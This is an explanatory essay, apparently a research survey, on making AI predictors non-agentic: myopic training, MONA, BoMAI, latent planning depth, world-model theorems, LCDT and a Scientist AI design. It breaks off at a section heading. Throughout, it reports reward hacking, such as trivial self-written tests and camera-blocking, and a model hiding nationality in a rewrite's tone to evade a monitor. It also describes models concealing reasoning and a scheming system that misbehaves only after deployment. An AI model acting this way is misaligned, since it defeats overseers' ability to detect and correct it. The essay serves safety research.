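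A second test is closer to a predictor, because the learner's only outputs were predictions. It had to predict two random numbers with an average of zero, so the best guess for both was zero. But a guess above 0.5 for one of them removed the randomness from the other at the next step, which made the next prediction easier but added at least 0.25 to the current expected squared error. A single learner stayed near zero, while large populations of learners under selection often learned to make the distorted guess.

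Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called *context swapping*, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that a learner that invests in the future leaves the benefit to whichever learner arrives next. This brought behaviour in both tests back to nearly normal, although small populations with very frequent selection still cooperated as much as 20 per cent of the time. Context swapping did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training made the predictions more accurate but also made users' interests drift faster and further. The extra drift appeared only in learners that were more than 60 per cent accurate, which suggests that the problem may grow with skill. The researchers had built the influence on users into the simulation, so the result doesn't show how large the effect would be on a real website.

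A company that trains twenty flood forecasters on live data and keeps the most accurate ones each quarter runs a similar selection step. If a forecaster's warnings lead operators to leave the gate alone, the river becomes easier to predict and the company is more likely to keep that forecaster. Setting γ to zero in each forecaster's training would not prevent this.

### A room with one door

A designer can also let a system plan within a fixed period but give it no reason to value anything that happens afterwards. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes such a system, called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). The computer is in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The system chooses its outputs to maximise the total reward for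 the current episode. If the operator presses the button to leave, the remaining steps receive a reward of 0 and the episode ends before the door opens.

All the rewards the system is optimizing for are fixed before any of its output can affect the outside world, so a plan to gain power there would earn it no reward. Cohen and colleagues argue that this would hold even if the system had correctly worked out how to carry out such a plan.

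They also point out a gap in the argument. The system has to learn where its rewards come from. The reward might be the number the operator types or the number stored in the computer's memory, and as long as nobody has tampered with the memory, no amount of data can distinguish the two hypotheses. If the second is right, the system could increase its reward by persuading the operator to start something outside that would later alter the memory.

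Their solution is to give the second hypothesis a lower starting weight. Each possible world model gets a starting weight proportional to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the number of memory cells it needs during an episode and β is a number between 0 and 1. A model that tracks the outside world during the episode should need more cells than one that tracks only the room. With β at one half, twenty extra cells reduce the starting weight by a factor of about a million.

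The safety theorem assumes that every sufficiently accurate model of the dangerous kind needs more memory than the true model. If so, the probability that the system eventually uses only harmless models approaches 1 as β approaches 0. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the system eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, whom it consults less and less often.

The theorem's guarantee holds only eventually, so it doesn't cover the period when the system is still learning. The evidence for the memory assumption is also thin, consisting of an intuitive argument and the observation that successful programs on a public leaderboard used more memory in larger environments. Nobody could build the system as described, because it would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives. A later version of the work, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information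 Theory* (2021), still calls the design impractical and makes only informal claims about the early period.

Limiting the horizon also does not make the answers true. A convincing wrong answer earns as much reward as a correct one, and the operator carries it out of the room. Cohen and colleagues think operators could fix this by trial and error, because the system gains nothing from harm outside the room. This seems reasonable for a faulty proof, but less so for advice whose effects people cannot undo.

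### Foresight from an overseer

Many useful plans also take several steps. Lowering the reservoir in September to make room for November storms wastes water at first, so a purely myopic controller would never learn to do it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to keep such plans while removing the incentive for plans like burying the gauge. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Training considers one step at a time, but the reward for that step has two parts:

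reward = immediate reward + approval.

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for later steps. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

At the dam, a hydrologist might give 2 points for lowering the water in September, because she knows about the storms. She gives nothing for the release that buries the gauge, so that release scores only its immediate loss of 1 point. This works even if she doesn't notice the trick, as long as she sees no reason to reward the release. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent would discover the later gains by experience and credit the release with them, whether or not anybody understood where they came from.

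Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control its present state and reward, but not later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the overseer's judgement of the present step. They call this kind of fault *single-step reward hacking*, in which one bad action earns a high reward by itself, and they do not expect MONA to prevent it. MONA is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which at least two steps earn a high reward only in combination.

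The researchers tested MONA in three environments, with the same rewards as ordinary reinforcement learning. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming task and then a program to pass them. A second model graded the tests for correctness but not coverage. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, and then a program that did little more than pass them. It earned a high measured reward, but its programs did badly on held-out tests. Training with MONA gave a lower measured reward but better programs. The researchers had prompted the model to act as a bad programmer at the start, to leave room for improvement, so the result may not carry over directly to normal training.

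In the second environment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to decide whether to lend. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. Ordinary training produced a model that avoided the monitor's penalty but still used nationality by encoding it in the tone of the rewrite, for example by describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. When the researchers switched only the nationality on an application, this model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's stayed at roughly the best score possible without using nationality.

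The third environment was a small grid in which the agent was meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and score twice. The fully myopic agent pushed in one box, while agents with longer training horizons learned to block the camera. The original study also trained neural networks on this task, and *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the results from that study's published data. The cheating rate was 91.5 per cent after ordinary training and zero after MONA, and the MONA agent did what the designers wanted 99.9 per cent of the time.

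In that last case, MONA's foresight came from a perfect overseer, whose approval was computed from a policy that already behaved well. When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task. Even with large errors, the agent did well without cheating at some horizon, but a designer would have to find that horizon. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples. The best of these runs never cheated, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. That run had 1,536 training steps, against about a million in the original study, so the low figure is probably due more to short training than to the quality of the overseer.

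How the overseer forms an opinion matters a great deal. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers based the approval on what a frozen copy of the model decided after reading the rewritten application. The cheating came back, because the model being trained learned to steer the frozen copy through tone. The same thing would happen at the dam if the hydrologist ran a simulator to the end of the season and rewarded whatever gave the best gauge readings. Burying the gauge would then lose one point but earn 4.5 points of approval.

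Farquhar and colleagues expect a similar problem if the overseer asks a more capable forecaster, such as a prediction market. In the loan task, traders might notice the hidden signal, correctly predict a high reward and never mention why. The overseer would then reward the cheating because of their accurate prediction. An overseer who uses a predictor this way needs to ask both what the plan would do and how well it would score.

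### What does a short horizon cost?

An agent trained with MONA will almost by definition earn less measured reward than one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. In the experiments the lost reward came from cheating, so losing it was an improvement. But some good plans also look strange to people. In its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players took for a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA, because no overseer would have approved of it beforehand.

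MONA agents could still become better than people at many tasks, since judging a step is usually easier than thinking of it. The researchers developed MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer follow. They do not recommend it for today's systems, whose cheating they think developers can mostly detect and correct. But they do suggest it for special cases in which a developer cannot tolerate even rare hidden failures, because ordinary training against a weak monitor can teach a model to avoid detection.

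MONA does not prevent harm within a single step, so steps must be short enough for the overseer to judge accurately. A week may be short enough for a gate controller, but a very capable system might be able to do unacceptable damage in a single email. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the required step size is uncertain.

None of these methods makes the system's computation shallower. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that pursues only immediate goals need not contain a world model, but myopic training doesn't prevent it from having one. MONA only stops this part of the training from rewarding long schemes. An agent could still carry one out, for instance because of a character it picked up in earlier training.

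### How many steps fit into one pass?

A language model produces each piece of text in a *forward pass*, a single run of the network from input to output. *Latent planning* is planning that happens inside the network and never appears in the text. If a model can do only a little latent planning, it has to write out any long plan, where people or other programs can read it.

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measured how many steps models can plan this way. The task uses a star-shaped graph, with several branches of equal length running out from a central point. The model sees the connections and the point at the end of one branch, and has to name the first point on that branch. All the branches look alike from the centre, so the model has to trace the connections along the whole branch. The number of points on each branch sets the planning depth.

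In this task, a model that traces only part of the path back from the target, such as four of six connections, still has no basis for choosing a branch and scores no better than random guessing. The researchers trained each model on a single depth and corrected only its final answer, so it could not train on easier problems first. They counted a depth as solved if the model beat random guessing for at least one number of branches, by a margin that luck alone would produce 1 time in 100,000.

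| Model and test | Greatest depth above chance |
|---|---|
| Small transformer with 1.6 million parameters, trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B, after further training on the task | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o, after further training on the task | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, with worked examples in the prompt | 7 |
| Best models with further training, on problems deeper than they had practised | 8 |
| Models that wrote out their steps | 20, the deepest tried |

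The network behind GPT-4o is far larger than the small transformer, yet it planned only two steps further. Size helped much more with the number of branches than with their length. Even after further training, the models failed on a graph of only 13 points if it had two branches of six steps. GPT-5.4's figure is a lower bound, because OpenAI did not let outsiders train that model further. Xu and colleagues switched off its written reasoning for the test, and it reached five steps without worked examples.

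Models first learned to name any point next to the centre, which is no better than guessing. Then they either discovered the whole method or failed by memorising the training examples. The small transformer's internal activity suggests that it solved the graphs by working backwards from the target.

Models trained on five-step problems could solve some eight-step ones, although the same models learned nothing when training began at six steps or more. So the ceiling is mostly on what a model can discover from final answers alone, and a model that has found the method can apply it to longer problems. When the steps were written out, models learned to solve twenty-step graphs in 20 training updates. In earlier work that Xu and colleagues discuss, small transformers that Saparov and colleagues trained on a mixture of easy and hard problems could plan at least 15 steps in a single pass.

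A developer can't rely on the ceiling as a safety limit, because the right mixture of exercises would raise it, and ordinary training data also contains problems of many depths. GPT-5.4's training data evidently wasn't a very good mixture for this task. But star graphs are designed without the shortcuts that real problems often have, so a model may get further with a practical plan than its score here suggests.

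### Looking for plans inside the network

Counting solved puzzles shows how deeply a model can plan when it has to. Other researchers have looked for plans in a model's internal activity while it writes ordinary text. This is hard because a later word can be predictable from that activity without any planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model counting 0, 2, 4, 6, whose later outputs are easy to predict even though the model doesn't need to plan them.

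They therefore require evidence of cause and effect. A model plans a word if some internal representation causes it both to write that word later and to write something beforehand that prepares for it. In one of their tests, the model continues the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "an accountant", and a model that writes "an" must already have the word "accountant" in some form.

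Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All of them did well when the right article was "a", the more common one. Only the largest reliably wrote "an" when it was needed, and the two smallest always chose "a". The researchers found features, or patterns of activity inside the models, that stood for the planned word. Switching these off made correct uses of "an" less likely, and amplifying them fivefold corrected many mistakes, even in the middle-sized models.

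This is planning, but only one word ahead. The same models planned much less when they completed rhyming couplets. The larger ones found a rhyme more than half the time and often represented one early, but they seldom shaped the line to lead up to it. Earlier work found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku did do this. Given a line about a carrot, the model represented the word "rabbit" in advance and wrote a second line that led up to it.

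Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) measured the horizon more broadly in *Internal Planning in Language Models*. They trained small transformers, compressed their internal states into simple codes, and calculated how much information the state before the first output word shared with the state behind each later word. In an artificial grammar, this shared information fell to about a fifth of its initial level by the tenth word. When the models had to find a path through a graph, the shared information stayed high for later points. On short paths it was higher for the second point than for the first, as one would expect if the model worked backwards from the goal.

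The path-finding models also kept some information about a correct route they didn't take. On short paths, a model trained only to predict the next word held 7.6 times as much information about the unused correct route as about a wrong one. On longer paths the ratio fell to 1.45. Training models to predict several words at once made no consistent difference.

These measurements show correlations inside a model, so by Hanna and Ameisen's standard they don't prove planning. Still, they fit the chess example. Training that scores one word at a time can produce a model that prepares for much later words if the task demands it, so nobody can infer a model's computational depth from its training horizon.

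### Engineers want more depth

Shallow latent planning is a weakness that safety researchers find useful, but most engineers see it as a fault to correct. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) corrected it by having a model run its network several extra times before it writes the next word. Each time, the model feeds its internal state back in as if it were another word, without turning it into text. During training, the researchers compare these hidden steps with the words that actually come next, which teaches the model to look ahead.

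A two-layer model with this training solved 35.5 per cent of full-size Sudoku puzzles, compared with 12.5 per cent for the same model with ordinary training. On four-by-four puzzles, the training raised the model's score from 78 to 93.5 per cent, while a 32-layer model with ordinary training reached only 80 per cent. The gain in mazes was much smaller, from 18.5 to 21.5 per cent. When the researchers added the method to existing language models with up to a billion parameters, the results were mixed and on the whole no better than before. The method is therefore unproven at the scale of commercial models, but it shows how a change in training can increase hidden planning without adding layers.

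Commercial models have become considerably better at hidden reasoning anyway. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, gave them mathematics problems to solve without writing down any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to a Chinese news report on the tests, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The best earlier models had managed problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

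Minutes of a student's time don't correspond directly to steps through a graph, because a model might recognise a problem that a student has to work out, or try several approaches at once, and neither requires a deep chain of steps. Xu and colleagues thought the limit they found was unlikely to vanish abruptly in the strongest models, but GPT-5.4's seven steps may no longer describe the frontier. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

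Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that a model's ability to reason without writing its steps down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict a huge body of text. If better pretraining causes the improvement, a developer may find it hard to make a model a better predictor without also deepening its hidden planning.

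### A chain of shallow steps

Even a firm limit on what a model can do in one forward pass would not limit the system, because each pass can read what earlier passes wrote. A transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, sends information up through a fixed stack of layers, so a chain of dependent calculations within one pass can't be longer than the stack. To use a result from the top in a new calculation at the bottom, the model writes it down as text and reads it back in the next pass. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore describes written reasoning as the model's working memory and argues that any sufficiently long chain of thought has to pass through it. In the star graphs, planning failed at six steps without written reasoning and succeeded at twenty with it.

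This helps anyone who wants to read a model's plans, as long as the writing means what it appears to mean. The loan experiment shows that it may not. The rewritten application looked like an ordinary summary, but it carried the applicant's nationality from one step to the next despite a monitor designed to detect it.

A scaffold can extend the chain further, even if the model writes only a forecast. Suppose the water board's predictor answers only questions about the coming week, and the board describes the reservoir by one of 20 water levels. With three gate settings, there are 60 questions. Once a programmer has the 60 answers, an ordinary program can plan a whole season. It first finds the best setting for each water level in the last week, then uses those results to find the best settings for the week before, and so on back to the present. A ten-week plan takes 600 small calculations,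 far fewer than the 59,049 sequences of settings the program would otherwise have to score, and a hundred-week plan takes 6,000. If the chance of rain changes from week to week, the programmer needs separate answers for each week, which makes 600 questions for a ten-week plan.

The predictor in this example has a planning depth of one, and the system around it has whatever depth the programmer chooses. Forecast errors put some limit on the system's depth. If each weekly forecast of the water level has a 95 per cent chance of being correct, and the errors are independent and never cancel out, ten forecasts in a row are all correct only about 60 per cent of the time. But a program that measures the real water level every Monday and plans again avoids much of this problem, and a better predictor reduces it further.

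A developer could try to limit the whole chain. *Conditioning Predictive Models* advises against feeding a model's answers back into it, which has this effect. A developer can enforce part of this advice by limiting the length of each answer and keeping no notes between sessions. However, the programmer at the dam can still store the 60 answers in a spreadsheet and use them to plan the season.

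## Can an AI's world model be limited without spoiling its predictions?

The programmer's 60 stored answers are a small world model of the reservoir, so a designer might try to limit what a system knows instead of how many steps it computes. But a predictor's forecasts draw on the same knowledge as an agent's plans. A 2025 theorem makes part of this connection precise.

### What an agent's choices give away

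In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that a machine could behave intelligently without an internal model of the world, because the world is its own best model. Richens and colleagues tested this idea mathematically by asking whether an agent could do many tasks well without learning how its environment works.

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent sees the whole state and can get from any state to any other. The probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′ never changes. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. Its *depth* n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The agent has a maximum *failure rate* δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. An agent with δ = 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as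 the best possible agent.

An observer can learn a transition probability by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose the observer wants to know how often a full reservoir returns to its normal level within a week when the gate is on medium, and the true probability is 0.3. The goal concerns the next ten weeks that start with a full reservoir and the gate on medium. The agent has two ways to meet it:

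- set the gate to low today, and then have the level return to normal in at most r of those ten weeks;
- set the gate to high today, and then have the level return to normal in more than r of them.

If r is 2, the "at most" option has a probability of 0.38, so a perfect agent sets the gate to high. If r is 3, the probability is 0.65, so it sets the gate to low. An observer who knows the agent is perfect can infer from this switch that the true probability is between about 0.26 and 0.35. The agent's first move under each goal is enough, so the observer doesn't have to wait ten weeks. These goals have a depth of 21, with two subgoals for each week and one for the first move.

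Theorem 1 turns this method into a guarantee that also covers imperfect agents. If P is the true probability and P̂ is the observer's estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The bound for P = 0.5 works out as follows:

| Goal depth n | Perfect agent (δ = 0) | Agent with δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | above 1 |
| 51 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 201 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| 501 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

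An error bound of 0.71 is uninformative, because an estimate of a probability of 0.5 can't be off by more than 0.5 anyway. But the bound shrinks as the goals get deeper, even for an agent that usually fails. So an agent with some reliable skill at very deep goals must have learned an accurate model.

The guarantee is weaker for rare events. With the gate on high, the chance of a flood is 0.02, but at depth 51 a perfect agent's choices reveal it only to within 0.028, an error larger than the chance itself. Guaranteeing an error below 0.002 would take goals about 9,800 subgoals deep. An agent can therefore be quite competent and still know little about unlikely disasters, which are often what people most want a predictor to warn them about.

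The guarantee does not hold at depth 1. In Theorem 2, Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal for every goal that its first action must achieve immediately, its choices put no limit on any transition probability. For example, an agent only has to rank the settings to pick the one least likely to cause a flood next week. Flood risks of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.02 lead to the same choice as risks of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70, so nobody could prove from such choices that the agent has a world model.

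Real agents rarely meet the conditions of Theorem 1, which require some competence at every goal up to depth n. To test how much this matters, the researchers trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from records of random behaviour, some longer than others. Every agent failed completely at some goals, whatever the depth, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. The researchers could still recover the environment's transition probabilities from the agents with a low average error. This error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which the agent kept its average failure rate to 4 per cent. Quadrupling that depth therefore roughly halved the error.

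The method can turn an agent into a predictor, the reverse of turning a predictor into an agent by putting a loop around it. Richens and colleagues suggest that people could extract world models from capable agents and use them to check the agents' plans. This would be laborious in a large environment, since even their small one has up to 2,000 transition probabilities to estimate. The theorem shows that an agent's behaviour contains the information in a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. Real environments also break some of the theorem's assumptions, for example because no sequence of gate settings can restore a dam that has burst.

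### Random choices and hidden states

The original proof assumes an agent that sees everything and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For agents that randomise, the result requires a failure rate below one half. This is because an agent that flips a coin between the two options of every either-or goal succeeds at least half as often as a perfect agent, yet its choices reveal nothing about its world model. The guarantee is also somewhat weaker. For P = 0.5 and no avoidable failures, the error bound rises from 0.10 to 0.18 at depth 51, and from 0.05 to 0.07 at depth 201.

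Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough if the agent doesn't randomise. In the reservoir example, the observer could ask the agent to choose between one return to the normal level and several consecutive failures to return. If P is 0.3, a perfect agent prefers one return (0.30) to four failures (0.24), but three failures (0.34) to one return. From these two choices, the observer can infer that P is between about 0.28 and 0.32. An observer can therefore recover a world model from the choices of a less general agent than the original theorem assumed.

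In the extension to partly observed environments, the goals have to refer to the true state of the reservoir, even if the agent sees only a faulty gauge. The agent can therefore achieve a goal without noticing. The theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the agent can do as well as possible on these goals by choosing the right first move and then acting at random until the required events have happened. Cifuentes points out that if the goals refer to observations instead, an optimal agent need not know the underlying world. Rewarding speed might also make the result false.

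Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, extend the theorem differently (POMDPs are decision processes that an agent observes only in part). They assume that the environment sometimes restarts, so an observer can recreate a situation and question the agent about it repeatedly. An agent that is optimal for a rich enough set of goals must then encode a model that predicts its observations. If the restarts recreate the situation only approximately, this adds a small error. The assumption suits simulators and games better than dams, because past storms can't be recreated.

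### The implication runs one way

All these results show that an agent that can reach many deep goals must have learned how its environment works. But a system can have this knowledge without being an agent. For example, the table of flood and shortage probabilities is a world model, but it doesn't operate the gates.

The theorem gives designers a way to limit agents. If a system's world model leaves a probability of 0.5 uncertain by more than 0.10, the system cannot be a perfect agent for all goals of depth 51. But the same uncertainty also spoils its predictions, because an error of 0.10 in a predictor's model becomes an error of 0.10 in its answer.

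An error that badly distorts a forecast can leave a decision unchanged. With the original costs of 10 for a flood and 4 for a shortage, the agent at the reservoir picks medium. Suppose its model gave the flood risk on low as 0.14 instead of 0.30. The expected cost of low would fall from 3.08 to 1.48, which is still above the 1.40 for medium, so the agent would still pick medium. But a family on the flood plain that relied on the forecast would think its flood risk was about half what it really was. Errors can add up over a long plan, but for short plans, making the world model less accurate may ruin its predictions before it stops the agent from choosing effectively.

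Richens and colleagues also note that an accurate world model is enough, in principle, to work out a good policy for any well-defined objective. Designers therefore can't remove the part of a general world model that is useful for planning and keep the part that is useful for prediction. They can only remove particular facts, which blocks only the plans that depend on those facts. For example, a system that knows nothing about fish can still work out how to flood a town. The obvious facts to remove are those a system would need to escape control, such as how its operators behave and what the system itself is.

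### Leaving out the operators

Suppose the developers delete everything about the water board from the training data and keep the rainfall and river records. The system then has little basis for predicting that an alarming report will make the operator open the gate, so it can't choose its reports to bring that about.

A system that has no information about operators can still answer questions about a given setting, such as how likely a flood is with the gate on high. But residents want to know whether the town will flood, and that depends on which setting the operator chooses. If operators keep to their usual habits, with the gate on low 50 per cent of the time, medium 40 per cent and high 10 per cent, the chance of a flood is about 19 per cent. If a storm warning leads nine out of ten operators to choose high while the rest stay on low, the chance is about 5 per cent. The system can't determine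 which figure is right.

Limiting the world model does more harm if the predictor is meant as a safety check on other systems. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues want their guardrail to catch harms such as an AI persuading its operators to switch off monitoring, or a chatbot gradually damaging its users' mental health. Estimating the probability of either requires a good model of people.

The system may also infer some of what the developers deleted. The river drops on Monday mornings, seldom on public holidays, and more sharply when a storm is on its way. A good model of the river would explain this pattern by assuming that something upstream follows a work schedule and responds to weather forecasts. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues rely on a similar process in their own design, expecting a model to infer hidden facts because one such fact can explain many separate records. But a model that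 infers that somebody operates the gate would still have to learn much more to know how to frighten them. Deleting the data could limit a narrow river model for a long time, but a predictor trained on general human writing would learn about operators from many other sources.

### Choosing as if nobody will react

Another approach keeps the world model intact but restricts how the system uses it to make choices. *Causal decision theory* is the rule of choosing the action whose effects are best. An online essay, *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, proposes a "lonely" version of this rule. Before choosing, the system cuts the last link in every path in its causal model that leads from its choice to another agent's decision or to one of its own later decisions, and gives each of those decisions a fixed set of probabilities. It therefore chooses as if nothing it does could change what anyone decides.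 Since it makes the cuts only when it chooses, it can keep learning from a model in which its actions do affect people.

Suppose a system writes the weekly report and its goal is to prevent floods. Under LCDT, it assumes that the operator will stick to the usual mix of settings, so it calculates a 19 per cent chance of a flood whether the report is accurate, exaggerated or blank. It therefore has no reason to lie or to tell the truth. The essay concedes that such a system could not even ask a person to open a door for it.

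The essay therefore recommends LCDT mainly for simulation. A system that aims to give the answer a particular person would give can succeed without changing anyone's decision, so it still has a reason to be accurate under LCDT. It also has no reason to make the person easier to predict. In one of the essay's test problems, an ordinary causal reasoner tampers with its internal model of the people it is imitating so that they always give the same answer, but an LCDT system expects no benefit from doing this.

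In another of the problems, a system wants to misbehave but doesn't know whether it is still in training. Misbehaving in training earns 1 point and ends the game, while misbehaving after deployment earns 4. With one round of training and one of deployment, a system that could set its odds in advance would do best to misbehave with a probability of 5/8. This earns 1.56 points on average, compared with 1 point for always misbehaving. LCDT misbehaves every time, because it assumes that its conduct in training can't influence the overseer. This exposes the system's bad goal while the developers can still correct it, though LCDT does not improve the goal itself.

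The essay and its commenters identify several ways for the rule to fail:

- **Unlabelled people.** The system has to know which parts of its model are agents. If it represents the operator as a collection of muscles and nerves, with no part labelled as an agent, it cuts nothing and can manipulate the operator freely.
- **Rewired controls.** The system could rewire the gate so that pressing "low" opens it to high. This changes what the operator's decision does, but not the decision itself. One reply was that the system would have no reason to hide the rewiring, so developers could catch it in training. But if they trained away the tricks they noticed, they would be left with the ones they had missed.
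- **Impossible predictions.** If the system considers burning a kite that somebody is flying, it has to assume that the person will go on steering the kite as before, although it also expects the kite to be gone. A commenter argued that a consistent LCDT system would have to believe it could influence nothing, because nearly any action changes what somebody is able to do next. A defender accepted the inconsistency, since it arises only when the system chooses and would not stop it from simulating people well.
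- **Neglected side effects.** The system might delete itself to free disk space, because it assumes that its later decisions will be the same either way.
- **Plans that bypass people.** The system could still start building a factory that serves its goal, if no other agent stands between the first step and the result and it expects to carry on the work later.

A predictor gives up fairly little by using LCDT, since it isn't supposed to persuade anyone. But LCDT only helps if the system uses it to choose. A predictor that works as intended doesn't choose its outputs for their effects, so the rule has nothing to restrict. If training accidentally gave the predictor a goal, it would pursue that goal by whatever rule it had learned, which might not be LCDT. The essay expresses the hope that overseers could one day check whether a model follows the rule, but they would first need a reliable way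 to label agents.

### Can a predictor lack a model of itself?

*Situational awareness* is a system's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances. A system without it could not plan to prevent its own shutdown, nor could it recognise tests and behave well only during them. In 2025, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues said their proposed Scientist AI would lack situational awareness. Critics replied that a strong predictor would form hypotheses about itself whether or not its designers wanted it to.

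The critics have a good case if the predictor is general. Its training data would include descriptions of AI companies, papers on how to build predictors and, for later versions, the published forecasts of earlier ones. The wording of a question also contains clues about who is asking and why. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues cite evidence that current AI systems can detect when someone is evaluating them. This evidence is imperfect because developers usually train such systems to describe themselves as AI assistants, and they would not train a pure predictor to do that.

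The 2025 paper also suggested asking the system to predict what would happen in an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no effect on anything. This prevents it from choosing a forecast that will make itself come true. Like LCDT, this approach changes the question and leaves the world model alone, and the system may need to know a good deal about itself to work out what to leave out. But its predictions then describe the imagined world instead of the real one. At the reservoir, the system would report a 19 per cent chance of a flood, the figure for operators who never see a warning, even if publishing the forecast would reduce the chance to 5 per cent.

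The 2026 design comes close to the critics' position. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues start from the observation that the predictor "is itself a part of the world". Their formal language includes statements about what probability the system releases in answer to each question, and about whether it withholds an answer. The predictor has to learn in training what would follow if the system released a particular probability, which means it has a model of the deployed system. The guardrail depends on these predictions because it compares the predicted harm from releasing an answer with that from withholding it.

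The predictor need not know that it is that system. An economist can forecast how markets will react to a central bank's announcements without being the central bank. But the released figures will usually match what the predictor would calculate, and a capable reasoner might well conclude that it is the system.

The design does keep some restrictions. The predictor has no memory between questions, which makes it harder to carry out a plan over many answers. The surrounding software can weaken this protection, however, because it may give the guardrail a history of past questions. In the predictor's causal models, a released prediction can affect the future but not the predictor's training data.

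Bengio, Richardson and colleagues do not include the predictor's ignorance of itself among the four ingredients of their safety argument. They rely instead on training that gives the predictor no preference about the effects of its answers. A system with no preference about whether a town floods would gain nothing from knowing which machine it runs on. But if training did give it a preference, it would already have a detailed model of how its answers affect the world.

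## How would a system built only to predict work?

LawZero's proposed Scientist AI keeps the world model as broad as possible. It instead limits how developers prepare the training data, what training rewards, and which answers the system releases. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues describe three stages. Developers first rewrite raw sources as records that show where each claim came from. They then train a network, the *Predictor*, to give the probability that a statement is true. Finally, ordinary program code determines whether each answer is released.

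Suppose a retired engineer tells the local newspaper that the foundation of a reservoir's dam is leaking, and the water board issues a press release denying it. In March, a gauge in the drainage tunnel under the dam recorded an unusually high flow. A resident wants to know whether there is a leak.

### From "X" to "somebody said X"

A language model trained on the newspaper article learns to continue it. If enough articles say that the dam leaks, the model will write that the dam leaks, whether or not it does. It also learns how people write when they want to alarm their readers or calm them down. LawZero hopes to avoid both effects through *contextualisation*, which turns "X" into "source S asserted X". The three sources would become records like these:

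- **Communication act:** J. Moss, a retired engineer, stated in the *Valley Gazette* on 4 April: "The dam's foundation is leaking."
- **Communication act:** The water board stated in a press release on 6 April: "The dam's foundation is not leaking."
- **Factual observation:** The drainage tunnel gauge read 40 litres a minute on 12 March.

A communication act records only that somebody said something, so it is true even if the claim inside it is false. The pipeline reserves a separate factual syntax for direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements, and treats nearly everything else as a communication act, including text that can't be true or false. For example, "Hello!" becomes a record that a certain person said hello.

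The factual syntax is also used to state hypotheses, such as "The dam's foundation is leaking", with no speaker attached. Nobody has recorded whether this is true, so the Predictor has to infer it from the records. The resident would ask her question in this form, because asking it as a communication act would tell her only how likely somebody is to say that the dam leaks.

To illustrate the benefit, Fornasiere and colleagues imagine the internet filling up with text that says the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model would become more likely to say so too. A model trained on contextualised data would learn more about the people who make the claim, but it need not become more confident that they are right. Likewise, if a hundred websites copied the engineer's interview, the copies would provide very little evidence of a leak.

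The line between the two kinds of record is still unclear. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues want the pipeline to treat published scientific theories as communication acts. But LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a plain-language account of the design, gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement. That claim is well established, but researchers inferred it from many studies. The classification matters because the Predictor's target treats factual records as certain, so no later evidence could lower their probability. Measurements can be hard to classify too, because most reach the training data in documents that somebody wrote. If the water board had published the gauge reading, a strict pipeline would record only that the board reported it.

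### What the Predictor estimates

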